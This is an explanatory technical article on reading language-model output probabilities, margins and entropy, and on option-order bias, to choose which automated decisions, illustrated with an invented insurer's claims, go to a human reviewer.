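# Using output probabilities and disagreement between models to decide which language model decisions a human should review

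## How a language model's decision comes with probabilities, and why some decisions go to a person

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies and public bodies use language models to decide, for example, whether a post breaks a rule, which department should get a letter, or whether a refund goes through. The model receives the case as text, and the text it adds is the decision. Some of these decisions will be wrong, but having a person check every one would save no work. The usual compromise is to let most decisions take effect and have a person check the rest, but it is difficult to choose which ones to check.

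A language model's output probabilities can help determine which decisions a person should review. The model assigns a probability to every answer it could have given, and an answer only slightly more probable than the next seems a better use of a reviewer's time than one with no close alternative. A second model's response to the first model's answer can also help. Neither signal directly measures whether a decision is right, so how well each one tracks correctness has to be checked case by case.

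Take an invented insurer whose model sorts incoming claims into three groups: pay, refuse, or ask the customer for documents.

### From logits to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes each picked token's probability as one factor in the probability of the complete response, so the probability of a long answer is a product of many terms.

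Teaching material from Stanford University shows how to turn a classification into a next-word question by giving the model a sentence, adding the words "The sentiment of the sentence is", and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The insurer's prompt works the same way. It contains the claim and the policy, and it stops where the decision should go. The next token is the answer token. Suppose that each of the three answers is a single token and that no other token has a noticeable probability at that point.

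The probabilities come out of the last step of the computation. Most of the network, in the description that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives, turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. A final matrix then turns that list into one raw score per token. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. Say that for a claim about a burst pipe the logits are 2.0 for "pay", 1.5 for "refuse" and −1.0 for "ask for documents". The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one:

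$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, the sum is over all three possible tokens, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, which add up to 12.24. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. But the exponential grows rapidly, so changing the differences can change the probabilities a lot. For example, raising the logit of "pay" from 2.0 to 3.0 raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.81. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced many high-confidence errors of neural networks to this rapid growth.

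The temperature stretches or squeezes the differences. At $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002; at $T = 2$ they become 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11. Their order never changes. (Dividing the logits by a number fitted on labelled cases is also a way to correct overconfident probabilities, but that is a separate use with a temperature of its own.)

The system still has to choose an answer. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so the burst-pipe claim gets "pay" however often the insurer runs it. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At $T = 1$, a hundred runs of the same claim would give roughly 60 payments, 37 refusals and 3 requests for documents. This variety is welcome in writing stories, but it is hard to defend to a customer whose claim was refused by chance. Lowering the temperature towards zero brings sampling closer to greedy choice.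 Under greedy choice, the temperature does not affect the answer, but it does change the probability that the formula gives that answer, so a figure of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

### What the 0.60 refers to

The 0.60 is the probability that the model's next token is "pay". Even in a model with no defects, this can differ from the probability that paying is the correct decision.

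*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show that the probability of giving an answer can differ from the chance that the answer is right. If the coin lands heads six times in ten, someone who wants to guess unseen tosses correctly as often as possible should always say "heads". They then say "heads" with probability 1, but each guess has only a 0.6 chance of being right. Language models first learn to imitate text, but later training rewards them for good answers, which pushes them towards always giving the most likely answer, as the person guessing the toss does. Similarly, if experts would pay six in ten insurance claims with exactly the same paperwork, the best single answer for each is "pay", and a model that had learned to give the best answer would say "pay" with a probability close to 1.

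The probabilities can also be wrong because of how people write. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model could similarly give "refuse" a higher probability just because letters of refusal are common in its training text.

On this view, researchers who keep finding that chat models are overconfident are making a category error, since nobody should have expected the output probability to equal the chance of being right. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write a probability as part of its answer, though they concede that these written probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

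The argument seems right that the number shouldn't be taken at face value, but it is weaker against using the number only to pick out doubtful claims. If training had pushed every answer to a probability of 1, the numbers would be useless for this too. However, reward-based training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, as Wagner and Abend themselves note, and in practice the probabilities of different answers still vary. Their usefulness for choosing which claims a person should see depends on whether they tend to be lower on wrong answers, which is an empirical question.

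### Acting on some cases and handing over the rest

Selective prediction, which older work calls a reject option, means that a system acts on some cases and hands over the others. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimal rule for pattern recognition systems, which is to accept the most probable class if its probability is high enough and reject the case otherwise. The cut-off depends on how serious errors are compared with rejections. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer cases. But Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities of the classes. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimated probabilities were far off. A language model's probabilities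 are likely to be inaccurate too.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the idea to modern neural networks. Its selective classifier consists of two functions. The first gives the answer, and the second returns 1 if the answer should take effect and 0 if it should not. In the simplest version, the second function compares a confidence score, such as the highest softmax probability, with a threshold. Two measures describe the results: coverage, which is the share of decisions that take effect without review, and the selective error rate, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

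Suppose the insurer knows the correct decision on each of 1,000 old claims, and the model gets 150 of them wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Lowest probability at which a decision takes effect | Decisions that take effect | Coverage | Wrong among them | Selective error rate | Claims for the reviewer | Wrong decisions among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15.0% | 0 | 0 |
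| 0.50 | 960 | 96% | 126 | 13.1% | 40 | 24 |
| 0.70 | 850 | 85% | 80 | 9.4% | 150 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 60% | 30 | 5.0% | 400 | 120 |

The model's decision on the burst-pipe claim, at 0.60, takes effect under the second row and goes to a person under the third. As review expands, it finds fewer errors per check. The first 40 claims contain 24 wrong decisions, so more than half of the checks find an error. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 250 checks and finds 50 more errors, or one in every five checks. Another 30 wrong decisions have a probability of 0.90 or more, and to find any of them the reviewer would have to start checking the 600 claims that look safest. The selective error rate also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes, and in practice there will be some.

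*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing a maximum error rate and looking for the highest coverage from fixing a minimum coverage and looking for the lowest error rate. If the insurer will accept no more than 5 wrong decisions in 100, it needs the 0.90 threshold and enough reviewers for 400 claims. If it has reviewers for only 150 claims, it has to use the 0.70 threshold and accept an error rate almost twice as high.

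The same pattern appears in real data. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it was right on 93.5% of them. When they asked for an error rate of at most 2%, the network classified 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. At a limit of 1%, it classified 78.6% and got 0.9% of those wrong. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 labelled images, using a method that keeps the error rate under its limit with a probability of 99.9%, and checked them on another 5,000. That guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it would no longer hold if a storm changed the mix of claims.

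### Ranking errors and stating their probability

This trade-off depends on how the probabilities rank the decisions, not on whether they are accurate. If every probability and the threshold were halved, the same claims would go to the reviewer. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise note that a confidence score need only provide a coherent ranking. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong decision as more doubtful than a random right one. Suppose three right decisions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.55. The wrong decision has the lower probability in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right decision, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC is useful for comparing signals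 because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare errors are. When errors are very rare, reviewers can receive mostly correct decisions even if the signal has a high AUROC.

Calibration is a different property. A signal is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the decisions given a probability of 0.60 turn out to be right. The insurer needs calibration to tell someone how likely a particular decision is to be wrong.

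A signal can be well calibrated without ranking right decisions above wrong ones, and vice versa. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model whose probability is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The ranking is perfect, so a threshold of 0.85 catches every error, but the model is miscalibrated because decisions marked 0.8 are never right. If the insurer's model instead gave every claim a probability of 0.85 and was right on 85% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so using its probabilities to choose claims for review would be no better than choosing at random.

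Real networks have tended to have good ranking but poor calibration. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for error detection. Their network misclassified 1.7% of images of handwritten digits. It gave those wrong answers an average probability of 86%, but the AUROC was still 0.97 because it nearly always gave correct answers an even higher probability. When the same network was given random noise, it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose. For a simple classifier that labeled film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC was 0.82.

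Those were small, specialised classifiers. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of the token that carried the answer, usually a letter. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). The more accurate models were better at ranking, which means giving correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones (the correlation was 0.83). The AUROC, which measures this ranking, ran from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, a small open model, to 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, where 0.5 is chance. They expected ranking to keep improving as models became more capable, which may be right, but it is an extrapolation from 14 models that are now more than two years old.

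The average AUROC also varied with the kind of question. It was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a deliberately confusing pronoun or gap, and 0.68 on HellaSwag, another of the five datasets, although the models were almost equally accurate on both. An insurer therefore could not infer from its model's accuracy how well the probabilities would separate correct decisions from wrong ones on its own claims. It would have to measure that on claims whose correct decision it knows.

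Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain below a threshold chosen using just 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero because nobody else answered the question. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions. The score of GPT-4 Turbo, which had far fewer wrong answers to withhold, rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

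## Setting up the decision so that its probabilities can be read

The burst-pipe example assumed that each answer is a single token and that no other token has a noticeable probability. Neither is true by default, so the insurer has to write the prompt to make both nearly true, and then check that the probability it reads belongs to the decision the model writes.

### One token for each answer

Suppose we ask the model what to do with the claim but don't list the permitted words. The model might give "pay" a probability of 0.40, "refuse" 0.25, "decline" 0.15 and "Refuse" 0.12, with the last 0.08 spread over other words. The three ways of refusing add up to 0.52, but greedy decoding selects "pay" because it is the most probable single token.

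Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave this problem its name. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense among the four options, but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but put "Canada" ahead when the other option read "U.S. of A." Their correction divides an answer's probability after the full question $x$ by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:":

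$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

A rare wording is improbable in both places, so its rarity roughly cancels. With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy school science questions. The corrected score is also no longer a probability. The insurer writes its own list of answers, so it can remove most of the competition instead of correcting for it.

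The simplest way to make the probabilities readable is to list the answers in the prompt, give each one a short code such as A, B or C, and ask for the code alone. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had their content moderation models answer with a single digit for this reason. The codes have to start with different tokens. The answers "pay in full" and "pay in part", for example, would start with the same token, so its probability could not distinguish them.

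Some variants of an answer will still appear, and the insurer can add their probabilities together. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) counts "red", "Red" and the same two words with a space in front as one answer. It also reports that models trained to follow instructions put almost all their probability on the listed options, so probability split among variants is probably a smaller problem now than it was with GPT-3.

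*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting cannot change the chosen answer as long as all the unlisted strings together hold less probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. In the example above, the gap between "pay" and "refuse" is 0.15 and the other strings hold 0.35, so the answer could change, and it does. If "pay" held 0.80 and "refuse" held 0.15, the remaining 0.05 could not change the answer. But if that 0.05 belonged to "Pay", the total for paying would be 0.85 instead of 0.80, and that difference can move a claim across a review threshold.

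The space before the code is easy to overlook, but it can affect both accuracy and the stated probabilities. Most tokenisers have one token for "D" and another for a space followed by "D". If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space, but if the prompt already ends with a space, it is the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 open models. Reading the token that includes the space improved every model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points, and the largest difference on any dataset was about 11 points. The average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. An insurer that changed the end of its prompt would therefore have to set its review threshold again.

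### Letters and positions

The codes that label the options can also bias the model's choice. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moving the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% when the correct answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

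An option's letter normally changes with its position, so Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate varied with the letter of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled B, reduced this to 5.1, but removing them and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0. This model's bias therefore came mostly from the letters, though some other models still clearly preferred certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not help; the standard deviation was 6.1 points.

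Asking the same question with the options rotated helps more. With three answers there are three rotations, so each answer appears once beside each letter. The insurer then averages each answer's probability across the three rotations. The figures here are invented.

| Order of the options (A, B, C) | Pay | Refuse | Ask for documents | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, refuse, documents | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | Pay |
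| Refuse, documents, pay | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Refuse |
| Documents, pay, refuse | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Pay |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 | Pay |

Paying is still ahead on average, but its lead over refusing falls from 0.23 to 0.07, and with one ordering the customer would have received a refusal.

Those results come from models of 2023, but the effect has not gone away. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. A question counted as flipped if the chosen answer changed with the rotation. More accurate models flipped much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because a flipped question has at least one wrong answer among its rotations. If the insurer's model is right 85% of the time across three rotations, at most 45% of claims can flip. But the relationship also held where this limit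 had no effect.

Ok and colleagues also show why a single bias score can mislead. When the options are rotated through every position, an answer that never changes lands once on each letter, so only questions whose answers flip can make the letter counts uneven. The unevenness equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by how strongly the flipped answers lean towards particular letters. Zheng and colleagues proposed estimating a model's general preference for each letter on about 5% of cases and dividing it out of the rest. This mainly reduces the lean and leaves almost as many flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly because some questions settled on the same wrong answer both times.

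They found that flips were concentrated where the top two answers had similar probabilities, which is their most useful result for choosing which claims to review. In a typical pairing of model and benchmark, a smaller gap between those probabilities predicted a flip with an AUROC of 0.85. The insurer can therefore predict fairly well from one run, with the options in one order, which claims would flip. It could rotate the options for every claim in a test sample, and in daily use only for claims where the gap is small. Claims that flip are good candidates for review, but the model may still be consistently wrong about claims that don't.

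The order of the options can change individual decisions even when the overall rate barely moves. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), one option was to say that the answer is unknown, much as the insurer's model can ask for documents. Using one fixed order instead of all three misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of individual items switched between an answer and "unknown" purely because of the order. An insurer that watched only its monthly rate of document requests would miss these switches.

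Position bias may be weaker in accurate commercial models, or just harder to detect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba of every possible order on four such models, which detected the bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above 95%, too few answers were wrong for a bias to show. The insurer's 85% is within the range where bias was detected. Repeating a claim in the same order can miss the bias, because *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that models which repeat their answer in a fixed order can still change it when the order changes. When the codes are numbers, a simple check from *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) is to reverse which number stands for which class, run the cases again and translate the answers back.

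Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put the same label in front of every option instead of distinct codes. They ask the model for the full text of its answer and match that text to the option closest in meaning. This cut the variance in accuracy when the options were reordered to a third of what it had been, with little loss of average accuracy. But the insurer would no longer have a single token whose probability it could read, so the method would suit it better as an occasional check than for daily use.

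### The first token and the written answer

A model can also write something before the code, such as "Sure". The probabilities at the first token are then for the opening word of a sentence. The insurer could still compare the probabilities of A, B and C at that point, but the comparison may not match the code the model goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token probabilities of six chat models favored a different option from the one in the written answer. For each question, they took the option letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. The prompt asked for only a single letter. On MMLU, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 13.2% with Llama 2 70B and 9.0% with Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2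 7B's written answers were correct on 41.0% of questions, compared with 34.9% for its first-token answers.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Wang and colleagues used survey questions and included a sample ending in "Answer: C". The first token of Llama 2 70B then favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A sample refusal in the insurer's prompt could push real claims towards refusal in the same way. When the options were reordered, the written answers changed less than the first tokens in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found the written answers more robust to reordering in cases where the two disagreed.

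The first token of a reply can match a valid code without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. It proposes prefilling, which means writing the start of the reply for the model so that the code comes next. Using digits as codes also avoids the confusion with the article.

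Near-certainty about the first token of a free reply still indicates little in newer models, although they keep to a format better than the old ones that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to begin with other tokens, including very improbable ones, it solved nearly as many problems. The 0.995 reflected a habit of phrasing, and a review threshold applied to it would let almost every answer through without human review.

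So the insurer should find the code in the written reply and read the probabilities at that position. It should also check, on a few hundred claims, that the code the model wrote is the most probable one there. Some mismatches are normal under sampling, but under greedy decoding the two should always match, so any mismatch points to a mistake in the software that extracts the code.

### Which tokens to score

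Many systems ask for a short explanation with the decision, for the reviewer to use. The insurer could then score the whole response, the words of the label, or just the label's first token. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) compared all three on legal documents.

Baratov and colleagues gave ten open models, from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, 123 contracts and 17 statements about each. For each statement, the model had to decide whether the contract entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it, which makes 2,091 decisions. Most of the models had to answer in a fixed format, with an explanation before the label. They ran everything three times with different random seeds at a sampling temperature of 0.3. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right on 81.2% of decisions.

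They took the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is near zero when the model gave the token a probability close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. A response's score was either the average of these values or the highest one. They then used a statistical test to check whether wrong decisions had higher scores than right ones, separately for each model, true label and seed. The table counts how many of the 30 combinations of model and label (ten models, three labels) showed a significant difference on all three seeds.

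| Tokens scored | Average over the tokens | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Label | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| First token of the label | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Measures computed over the whole response are weak because the explanation has many more tokens than the label. Suppose the explanation has 150 tokens and the label has one. If the label's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the sum of the negative logarithms rises by 0.50 and the average by only 0.003. A drop from 0.90 to 0.50 for a single word of the explanation has a larger effect, although it may only mean that the word has a good synonym. For the smallest Gemma model, the highest value even made wrong answers on entailed statements usually look more certain than right ones. Its AUROC was about 0.30, converted from the effect sizes that Baratov and colleagues give.

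The probability of the whole label and that of its first token gave nearly the same results, presumably because the first token almost determines the rest. Reading the first token's probability is enough if each label starts with a different token.

It still failed in more than half of the combinations. The two smallest Gemma models passed for all three labels, with AUROCs between about 0.65 and 0.89 for the label score. Gemma-4 26B, the most accurate model, passed for none. On entailed statements, its first-token score had an AUROC of at most 0.58, while the average over its whole response reached 0.76 to 0.82, the reverse of the general pattern. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Plaut and colleagues that more accurate models rank their errors better. But size is not the only difference between the models, because those above 20 billion parameters ran in a reasoning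 mode, and reasoning before the answer can inflate the label's probability.

The counts are limited evidence about routing. Passing the test shows that a difference exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful, and failing it can mean there were too few cases (only 220 of the 2,091 decisions were true contradictions). The tests also group decisions by their true label, which an insurer doesn't know when a claim arrives. The counts are a good reason to start with the label token, but they aren't enough to justify trusting it before it has been tested on the insurer's own claims.

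The same experiments show that requiring a format can help a lot, but not with every model. In the main runs, the models that had to follow the format left at most 0.6% of their answers without a readable label. When Baratov and colleagues removed that requirement and let Qwen-3.5 27B reason freely, 68.6% of its answers had no readable label. But when they required Gemma-4 26B to both reason and follow the format, almost none of its answers were valid.

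### What the provider returns

An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines can record the logit of every token. An insurer that uses a commercial model through an API, the interface by which its software sends requests to the provider, gets only what the provider returns, usually a list of the most probable tokens with their log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities). The 0.604 for "pay" appears as −0.505 and the 0.366 for "refuse" as −1.005. The difference, 0.5, equals the difference between their logits, so log-probabilities work as well as logits for comparing two answers that are both on the list.

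Published accounts conflict on which models return token probabilities and for how many tokens. Zheng and colleagues could not get probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and that the answer labels were consistently among them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT returned probabilities for at most five tokens and that Gemini returned none. A year later, Bachar and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from every model they tested, including Gemini, and computed their signals from the top five tokens.

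All of these are researchers' descriptions of what they could use, and providers change their terms, so they cannot show what is available in late 2026. The insurer has to look up the exact model in the provider's current documentation and then send a test request. Reasoning models need a separate test because they produce long text before the answer, and the insurer needs the probabilities at the answer token.

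A list of the five most likely tokens may leave out a possible answer. For example, if "A", "a" and versions with a space fill the list, the code for "ask for documents" may be missing. Its exact probability is then unknown, but it cannot be higher than that of the last token listed. If that token's probability is 0.004, the missing answer can safely be treated as negligible.

The insurer also has to know at which stage the software takes the values. Raw values come straight from the logits. Processed values come after one or more later steps, and each of these changes the numbers:

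- **Sampling temperature.** At a temperature of 0.5, the burst-pipe claim's 0.60 for "pay" becomes 0.73.
- **Truncation**, which drops some possible tokens and rescales the rest to sum to one. If it keeps only the most probable token, "pay" gets 1.00.
- **Format constraints**, which forbid every token that would break the required format. Suppose the raw probabilities are 0.30 for "pay", 0.10 for "refuse" and 0.60 for the openings of various sentences. With only the answers allowed, "pay" rises to 0.75, and the number no longer reveals that the model would probably have written something else.

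Baratov and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and a format constraint, but they do not say whether their probabilities are from before or after these were applied. This makes their scores hard to compare with those from other studies.

The serving software's documentation should state which kind of value it returns, but the insurer can also check quickly by sending the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and comparing the log-probabilities of "pay" and "refuse". If the values are raw, the difference between the two log-probabilities stays at 0.5 when the temperature is halved; if they are computed after the temperature is applied, the difference doubles to 1.0. The insurer can test for the effects of the format constraint and truncation in the same way, by sending the prompt with and without each. Raw values are better to store because the insurer can compute the processed values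 from them if it has all the logits, but it can't recover a forbidden or dropped token's raw value from the processed ones.

### What to store for each decision

With the following record, someone can recompute the signals later, or find out why they changed.

| Item | Entry for the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, with the order of the options and any final space | A = pay, B = refuse, C = ask for documents; ends in "Answer:" with no space |
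| Versions of the model and the serving software | Full names and dates, and the numerical precision of the weights if known |
| Settings | Greedy choice, temperature 1, no truncation, no format constraint |
| Complete reply and the position of the answer token | A space and "A", first token |
| Every log-probability returned at that position, with the exact token | A: −0.505; B: −1.005; C: −3.505 |
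| Stage at which the software takes the values | Raw, confirmed by the temperature test |
| Answers in the other orders, if tested | Refuse; pay |

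## Computing the margin, the entropy and the effect of truncation

To decide whether a person should check the burst-pipe claim, the insurer has to reduce the three log-probabilities it recorded to a single number. The usual formulas are short, and several are the same signal under different names.

### Five signals from one set of probabilities

We write the probabilities of the $n$ possible answers, from highest to lowest, as $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, and the matching logits as $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n$.

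| Signal | Formula | Burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $p_1$ | 0.60 |
| Logit margin | $z_1 - z_2 = \ln(p_1/p_2)$ | 0.50 |
| Probability margin | $p_1 - p_2$ | 0.24 |
| Entropy | $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.78 nats |
| Normalised entropy | $H/\ln n$ | 0.71 |

The two forms of the logit margin are equal because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. A logit margin of 0.5 means that "pay" is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as probable as "refuse".

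Entropy adds up a contribution from every answer, equal to the answer's probability times the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The contributions are 0.30 for "pay", 0.37 for "refuse" and 0.11 for "ask for documents", which total 0.78. Entropy is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ answers are equally probable. Dividing the claim's entropy by $\ln 3 = 1.10$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Many papers use base-2 logarithms and give entropy in bits (0.78 nats is 1.12 bits), which changes the numbers but not the ranking of claims.

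Bachar and colleagues, whose content moderation system sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, computed eight signals of this kind from the five most probable tokens. Four are the entropy, the normalised entropy, one minus the normalised entropy, and the "effective choices", the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy (2.18 for the burst-pipe claim). Because the number of tokens is fixed at five, all four rank cases in the same order of doubt. Two more, the ratio $p_1/p_2$ and the probability margin divided by $p_1$, rank cases in the same order as the logit margin. The eight signals therefore give only four different rankings, so listing them all can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

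All five signals in the table depend on the temperature. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides the logit margin by $T$, and the other four signals are computed from the new probabilities. If the insurer has the probabilities of all the answers but not the logits, it can get the same new probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
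|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.73, 0.27, 0.002 | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 |
| Logit margin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability margin | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

With a review threshold of 0.70 on the maximum probability, the decision would take effect at $T = 0.5$ but go to a person at $T = 1$.

### With two answers, every signal gives the same ranking

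Suppose the insurer's model could only pay or refuse. Let $p$ be the probability of the chosen answer, which is at least 0.5; the other answer has $1-p$. Then

$$\text{maximum probability} = p, \qquad \text{probability margin} = 2p - 1,$$

$$\text{logit margin} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The maximum probability and both margins rise with $p$. The entropy falls as $p$ rises, because its derivative, $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, is negative for every $p$ above 0.5. All four measures therefore rank claims from most to least doubtful in the same order. They have the same AUROC, and a threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, a maximum probability of 0.70 corresponds to a probability margin of 0.40, a logit margin of 0.85 and an entropy of 0.61 nats.

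Combining the signals adds no information, because any average of them, or any rule that requires two of them to agree, still depends only on $p$. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) makes the same point about active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that would be most useful to label. The paper deals with two classes, and its code uses only the maximum probability.

The equivalence holds for exact numbers but can fail after rounding. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 both round to 1.000 at three decimals, while their logit margins are 9.2 and 11.5. An insurer that wants to rank its most confident decisions should keep the log-probabilities.

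A system with more than two answers can come close to the two-answer case. Bachar and colleagues gave their models four codes, for yes, no and two kinds of "inconclusive", but the inconclusive cases made up less than 5% of the data. They tested seven models on texts and nine on videos. In those 16 tests, the AUROCs of the maximum probability, the probability margin and the entropy differed by at most 0.008, and by less than 0.004 in 15 of them. Adding other information had a larger effect. They trained a combined score on labelled cases, using the probabilities, the confidence that the model stated in words and a marker for "inconclusive" answers. This score had a higher AUROC than the best single signal for all seven models on texts (0.93 against 0.84 for GPT-4o mini), but a lower one for six of the nine models on videos.

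### Where margin and entropy disagree

Now suppose the insurer adds two answers, "send an assessor" and "pass to the fraud team", and two claims have the same maximum probability.

| | Water damage | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01, and almost nothing on the last two | 0.50, and 0.125 on each of the other four |
| Probability margin | 0.01 | 0.375 |
| Logit margin | 0.02 | 1.39 |
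| Entropy (nats) | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.46 | 0.86 |

(The logit margin and the entropy of the theft claim are both $\ln 4$, which is a coincidence.)

The water claim is far more doubtful by either margin, but the theft claim is by entropy. If the probabilities were accurate, each decision would have an even chance of being wrong, and the maximum probability would give all the information needed to find errors. The other signals would then describe the kind of doubt. The reviewer of the water claim has to choose between two answers, and a small change to the prompt might have reversed the decision. Ok and colleagues found that such close pairs are the ones that flip when the options change order. The reviewer of the theft claim gets little help from the model's second choice and has to assess the claim almost from scratch.

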